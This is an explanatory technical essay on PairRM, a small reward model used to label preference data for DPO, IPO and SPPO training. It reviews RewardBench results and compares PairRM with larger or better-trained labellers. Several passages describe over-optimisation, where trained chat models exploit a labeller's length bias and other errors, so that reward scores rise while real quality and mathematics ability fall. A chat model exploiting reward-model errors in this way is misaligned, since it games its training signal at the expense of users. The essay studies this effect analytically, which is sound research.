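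Meng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They report that the preferred and rejected answers in their PairRM-labelled Mistral data had comparable lengths. UltraFeedback's original pairs, based on GPT-4's ratings, had a strong length bias. They also tried a version of DPO that divides each answer's Δ, its change in log-probability, by the answer's length. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% with the original UltraFeedback pairs, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% with the PairRM pairs. This fits with the PairRM labels having little length bias to correct.

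DPO may be part of the reason the answers of Snorkel's model grew by more than a thousand characters. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers produce larger updates, and Meng and colleagues note that this can bias DPO towards long answers. The details of training also matter a great deal. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral with nine different methods on the same PairRM labels, and the average answer ranged from 1,784 to 3,245 characters, in every case longer than the original model's. But when they repeated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with PairRM as the labeller, six of the nine methods made the answers shorter.

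Repeated rounds could turn a slight preference for length into a large one, since each round starts from answers that the previous round lengthened. In Wu and colleagues' three rounds of DPO with PairRM, answers grew from 1,723 characters to 2,028 and then 2,189. Snorkel's answers were much longer, at 2,736 characters, even though it used the same starting model, prompts and labeller.

I think PairRM has at most a mild preference for length, which Snorkel's training amplified. This is a weaker claim than Snorkel's, and it doesn't explain the size of the effect. Meng and colleagues measured lengths only for answers from the original Mistral model, and the labels may have differed by round three. Snorkel released its training dataset, so this could be checked by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers in each round.

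### GPT-4 on both sides

PairRM and the AlpacaEval judge may share preferences other than the one for length. PairRM was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model also decides who wins on AlpacaEval. If GPT-4 favors a certain tone or layout, for example, PairRM could have learned that preference and passed it on to Snorkel's model, and the judge would then have rewarded it. Some of the gain would then reflect GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. Snorkel also took its prompts from UltraFeedback, so PairRM may have been labelling answers to questions in its training data, which could make its labels better than they would be on new questions.

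This is an inference, and the experiments with PairRM do not test it. However, AlpacaEval's leaderboard page warns that a GPT-4 judge may favor models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. Snorkel did not train its model on GPT-4's answers, and Wu and colleagues stress that their models used no answers or preferences from GPT-4. That is true of their own training, but GPT-4's preferences still reached their models indirectly through PairRM.

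A small test by Dubois and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and the win rates changed with the judge but the order of the models did not. However, none of the five was trained on PairRM's labels. Meng and colleagues got human votes for one of their models, a version of Google's Gemma 2, which rose from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena after training. That model learned from the labels of a different and stronger reward model, so the result supports the general recipe more than PairRM itself. A direct test would be cheap enough. It would show people answers from Mistral and from Snorkel's model, matched for length, and ask which they prefer.

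### Other datasets and software

Snorkel did not plan to rely on PairRM for paying customers. Tran gives the example of a chatbot for a bank or an insurer, which must never give anything that resembles personal financial advice. A general reward model is not trained to apply that rule, so Snorkel would rather build a new model with the customer's own experts.

Others used PairRM on a much larger scale to label general chat data. The data-tools company Argilla and Hugging Face's H4 team used it to build OpenHermesPreferences, a dataset of a million preferences. They started from OpenHermes, an existing collection of prompts and answers. According to Argilla's announcement, the H4 team added answers from the chat model Mixtral, Argilla added answers from Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B, and the H4 team then ranked all three answers to each prompt with PairRM. Comparing each pair of answers in both orders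 takes six comparisons per prompt, so using GPT-4 instead could have taken millions of calls.

In this dataset, PairRM compares answers from different models, which may differ in style and length as well as in quality, whereas each of Snorkel's pairs came from a single model. Any bias toward a particular style would therefore matter more in these labels.

Argilla's distilabel, a library for generating training data, has a built-in PairRM step. Its documentation shows how to pass in a prompt and a list of answers and get the answers back ranked.

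Hugging Face's TRL library can use PairRM during training, through a method called online DPO. The model writes two answers at each training step and a judge immediately picks the better one, so there is no fixed dataset of labels. The quick-start example in the *Online DPO Trainer* documentation uses PairRM as the judge to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, which takes about an hour on eight GPUs. The documentation still used PairRM in 2026, although the judge is now in the library's experimental section.

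The same page shows a sample answer from the trained model about the best programming language. The answer is fluent and polite, but it gives Haskell, a functional language, as an example of an imperative one.

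## Whether a small reward model can be relied on

The case against relying on PairRM is that a model this small makes many mistakes on hard pairs of answers, that training on its labels magnifies those mistakes, and that a more accurate labeller produces a better chat model. If all three claims are true, developers who save money on labels get a worse chat model.

### PairRM on RewardBench

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can check. Their benchmark is called RewardBench. Bill Yuchen Lin, one of PairRM's three creators, is a co-author, so its low scores there did not come from a rival team. The pairs fall into four sections:

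- **Chat** (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's against Alpaca 7B's.
- **Hard chat** (456 pairs) includes trick pairs in which the worse answer is well written but responds to a slightly different request.
- **Safety** (740 pairs) mostly rewards refusing harmful requests, but 250 pairs involve harmless requests with alarming words, which a model should answer.
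- **Reasoning** (1,431 pairs) sets correct code or mathematics against versions with errors.

| Reward model | Parameters | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 0.4 billion | 90.2% | 52.2% | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| OpenAssistant (Pythia) | 1.4 billion | 88.5% | 48.7% | 65.3% | 77.5% |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| UltraRM | 13 billion | 96.4% | 55.5% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
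| Starling-RM | 34 billion | 96.9% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% |

Random guessing scores about 50% in every section. On the 456 hard chat pairs, it would usually score within 4.6 points of that, so PairRM's 52.2% is no better than guessing, and neither is its 49.0% on reasoning. Its 90.2% on chat is good, but telling GPT-4 Turbo's answers from Alpaca 7B's is much easier than the usual labelling job. In Snorkel's recipe, for example, all five answers came from the same model.

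The reasoning score also weakens the argument for reading two answers together. Jiang and colleagues expected joint reading to help most when a few words decide which answer is better. In many of RewardBench's code pairs, the two versions differ by only one or two tokens, yet PairRM could not identify the correct one.

PairRM scored 40.1% on safety, worse than random guessing. About two thirds of the safety pairs reward refusal, so a model that always picked the more compliant answer would score around 34%, not far below PairRM. Lambert and colleagues found this pattern in UltraRM, which chose correctly for 94.8% of the harmless requests but only 18% of the dangerous ones. They attribute it to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. PairRM probably has the same problem, since much of its training data also rewarded helpfulness.

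### Size and data

Different training data can fix the safety problem without a larger model. Better-PairRM, apparently maywell's retrained version, scored 83.2% on safety, twice the original's score. But its reasoning score stayed at chance, and its hard chat score fell to 39.3%. A larger size is not enough by itself either, since a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Beaver scored below PairRM in all four sections.

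Comparing models from the same family is a better test of whether size matters. A chat model trained with DPO can serve as a reward model, because the change in an answer's log-probability works as a score. When Lambert and colleagues tested AI2's Tülu 2 models this way, the overall score rose from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models rose from 55.0 at half a billion to 68.7 at 7 billion, but the 72-billion version scored 68.2. Size may therefore matter most among models as small as PairRM.

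By 2025, however, small reward models had improved enormously. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, argue that poor preference data had held back open reward models. They collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million, after a process in two stages:

1. People checked a small set of labels, using search engines for factual claims and running code where necessary. The researchers trained a reward model, found the checked pairs that it got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each. Chat models then labelled the new pairs, with human-labelled examples as a guide. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.
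2. Reward models from the first stage helped to filter tens of millions of other pairs, without further human work.

The smallest Skywork model has 0.6 billion parameters and averages 85.2 over the four sections of RewardBench. PairRM averages 57.9 over the same sections, and Starling-RM, which has 34 billion parameters, averages 82.7. Across seven benchmarks, the Skywork model averages 70.9, compared with 67.4 for ArmoRM and 70.4 for GPT-4o used as a judge.

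Size still helps when the preference data are this good. The average rises to 75.2 at 1.7 billion parameters, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. Better preference data also don't explain the whole improvement over PairRM, because the Skywork model started from Qwen3, a much newer language model than the DeBERTa model PairRM uses.

High RewardBench scores have become less informative, too. Liu and colleagues found that raising a model's score from about 80 to above 90 often brought no improvement on other tests. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder version, in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in other benchmarks. In June 2025 the top score was 77.2, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A month later, Skywork's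 8-billion-parameter model reached 78.2, and its 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 61.3, close to GPT-4o's 64.9.

*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to PairRM's design, using bidirectional text encoders with as few as 400 million parameters. These compete with models more than 175 times their size on reasoning and safety. They are weak on conversation, where PairRM did best, and the researchers could not train one model that performed well in every domain. A model of PairRM's size therefore need not fail on code and safety, but it may be too small to do well in every domain.

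### Three rounds against the same labeller

Mistakes in labels do the most harm when training pushes the chat model towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The chat model's score from the reward model then keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

A simple model shows which mistakes matter. Suppose an answer's score is $s = q + e$, where q is its real quality and e is an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

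$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is illusory. The other half is real, so random errors of this kind slow progress without reversing it. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a reward model overrates some feature of answers, such as length, the chat model can keep adding more of it.

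Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 against PairRM for three rounds with each of three methods. Write a for β times the change in the preferred answer's log-probability, and b for the same quantity for the rejected answer. For a single pair with a definite winner, the losses are:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(a - b)$ |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | $(a - b - 1)^2$ |
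| SPPO (self-play preference optimization) | $(a - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 + (b + \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between a (for the preferred answer) and b (for the rejected one) widens, while IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is exactly 1. Both allow the preferred answer to become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. SPPO, Wu and colleagues' method, sets a separate target for each answer, so the preferred one should become more probable and the rejected one less.

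SPPO also uses the strength of PairRM's preferences, which DPO throws away. In the experiments, its loss for each answer y was

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat{P}(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round and $\hat{P}(y)$ is PairRM's average estimate of the probability that y beats the five sampled answers. An answer with a 90% chance of winning has a target eight times as large as one with a 55% chance. Since η was 1,000, these targets were far out of reach, and in practice they set how hard training pushed each answer up or down.

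The table gives the results after each round. The PairRM column shows how often PairRM ranked the trained model's answers above the original model's. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | PairRM win rate | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Average length in characters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral | 50.0% | 17.11% | 1,676 | 41.93 |
| DPO, round 1 | 63.3% | 23.81% | 1,723 | 40.33 |
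| DPO, round 2 | 67.0% | 24.23% | 2,028 | 39.95 |
| DPO, round 3 | 75.0% | 22.30% | 2,189 | 32.30 |
| IPO, round 1 | 61.3% | 23.78% | 1,693 | 43.75 |
| IPO, round 2 | 70.7% | 21.08% | 2,660 | 39.20 |
| IPO, round 3 | 80.9% | 20.06% | 2,760 | 37.45 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 65.1% | 24.79% | 1,855 | 43.82 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 72.2% | 26.89% | 2,019 | 44.35 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 78.1% | 28.53% | 2,163 | 42.68 |

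IPO is the clearest case of over-optimisation. PairRM preferred its answers more often after every round, while the length-controlled win rate rose in the first round and fell in the next two. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited a bias in PairRM toward long answers. DPO's small fall on AlpacaEval in round three could be due to chance, since such win rates have a standard deviation of more than a point, but its loss of almost ten points in mathematics is too large to be explained that way.

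SPPO gained nearly as much as IPO when scored by PairRM, and it improved on AlpacaEval in every round without getting worse at mathematics. The same labeller can therefore lead to steady improvement or to decline, depending on the training method. However, SPPO's gains shrank from 7.7 points in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

The comparison may exaggerate SPPO's advantage over DPO. Snorkel's three rounds of DPO with PairRM reached 26.39%, well above the DPO runs by Wu and colleagues. They also chose each method's training settings by PairRM's win rate on held-out prompts, which favors settings that benefit from PairRM's mistakes. With a different judge, they might have chosen gentler settings for DPO and IPO.

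SPPO has a theoretical guarantee from game theory. In the game, two chat models answer the same prompts, and each is scored by how often its answers are preferred. The goal is a model that no other model beats more than half the time, which can exist even when preferences form cycles. Wu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of SPPO's updates approaches this goal, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T rounds. The proof applies to a mixture of the models from all rounds, but the experiments used the latest model after only three rounds. Because PairRM decides which answer wins, the guarantee applies only to PairRM's preferences and doesn't protect against its mistakes.

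Wu and colleagues also use best-of-16 sampling to argue that SPPO did not over-optimise. Letting PairRM choose among sixteen answers from the third-round model raised the length-controlled win rate by another 3.6 points, to 32.13%. This is reasonable evidence that PairRM's judgments were still informative about that model's answers, but it does not rule out errors that PairRM shares with AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge.

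### Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM

Meng and colleagues tested the third premise, that a better labeller gives a better model. They first labelled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PairRM, then repeated the experiment with ArmoRM, which is about twenty times larger and far more accurate on RewardBench. They trained with nine methods, including their own, SimPO. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

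where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. SimPO works with the average log-probability per token, so long answers do not count for more, and it needs no frozen copy of the model. The margin γ requires the preferred answer to lead by a certain amount.

Arena-Hard, the second test in the table, uses 500 difficult questions and a GPT-4 Turbo judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval, PairRM labels | AlpacaEval, ArmoRM labels | Arena-Hard, PairRM labels | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM labels |
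|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 30.5% | 36.6% |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | 26.4% | 27.3% |

The other five methods gained between 5.2 and 9.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and all nine also improved on Arena-Hard, by an average of 2.7 points. This is strong evidence that PairRM's labels were limiting the models' performance.

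Meng and colleagues changed two of SimPO's settings as well as the labeller, and left the rest alone. They raised β from 2.5 to 10 and γ from 1.4 to 3, which lowers the required lead per token (γ/β) from 0.56 to 0.30. The new values may account for some of SimPO's nine-point gain, but they cannot account for the gains of the other methods, which do not use SimPO's loss.

The swap also suggests that PairRM's poor judgment of reasoning was not the main cause of the losses in mathematics. The original Llama model scored 68.69 on GSM8K. After DPO, it scored 49.81 with PairRM's labels and 54.51 with ArmoRM's. SimPO's scores were similar, at 50.72 and 55.65. Switching to ArmoRM's labels therefore removed only about a quarter of the loss.

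The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, mattered more. Meng and colleagues trained the Llama model with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels, and its score on a version of GSM8K without worked examples fell from 78.5 to 57.4. With the learning rate halved, the score was 77.0 and the length-controlled win rate was 44.6%, almost the same as with PairRM's labels at the higher rate. The maths score of Google's Gemma 2 did not fall at any of the three learning rates they tried. Much of the apparent damage from a bad labeller may therefore come from training a particular chat model at too high a learning rate.

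### Accuracy and teaching

A more accurate reward model does not always train a chat model better. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 paper by Noam Razin and colleagues, for the finding that it also matters how much the reward model's scores vary among the chat model's answers to the same prompt.

The reason lies in how reinforcement learning updates a model. The direction of improvement is

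$$\nabla J = E\big[(r(y) - \bar{r})\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where r(y) is an answer's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that prompt. If all the answers get nearly the same reward, the update is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Suppose a chat model chooses between two answers with equal probability. One reward model always ranks them correctly but scores them only 0.01 apart. Another is right 90% of the time and scores them 0.6 apart. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the log-odds of choosing the better answer is a quarter of the expected difference in reward. That is 0.0025 for the first reward model and 0.25 × 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.12 for the second, so the chat model initially learns 48 times faster from the less accurate one.

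Multiplying all the scores by a constant would solve the problem in this example. It would not help if the scores were close together only for the kind of answers that one chat model writes. The reward model could then work well for training one chat model and badly for training another, even though its accuracy is the same.

This argument is a weak defence of PairRM, because developers mostly use it with DPO, where a larger score difference cannot make up for a wrong label. The argument applies better to SPPO, which adjusts the model more when PairRM's preference is stronger.

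Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a good guide to its performance in best-of-n, but less so in reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning on a Tülu 3 chat model. Low-scoring reward models did worse, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similar results, about as good as DPO's.

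The exceptions were reward models that started from a different model than the chat model did, or that were trained on different prompts. Some of these gave poor results despite top scores on RewardBench 2. This could help explain ArmoRM's advantage over PairRM, since ArmoRM and the chat model it labelled for both come from Llama 3, while PairRM comes from DeBERTa. But a shared origin is evidently not necessary when the labeller only picks the best and worst of five answers. Gemma 2 does not share ArmoRM's origin, yet training on ArmoRM's labels raised Gemma 2's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and 72.4% with SimPO.
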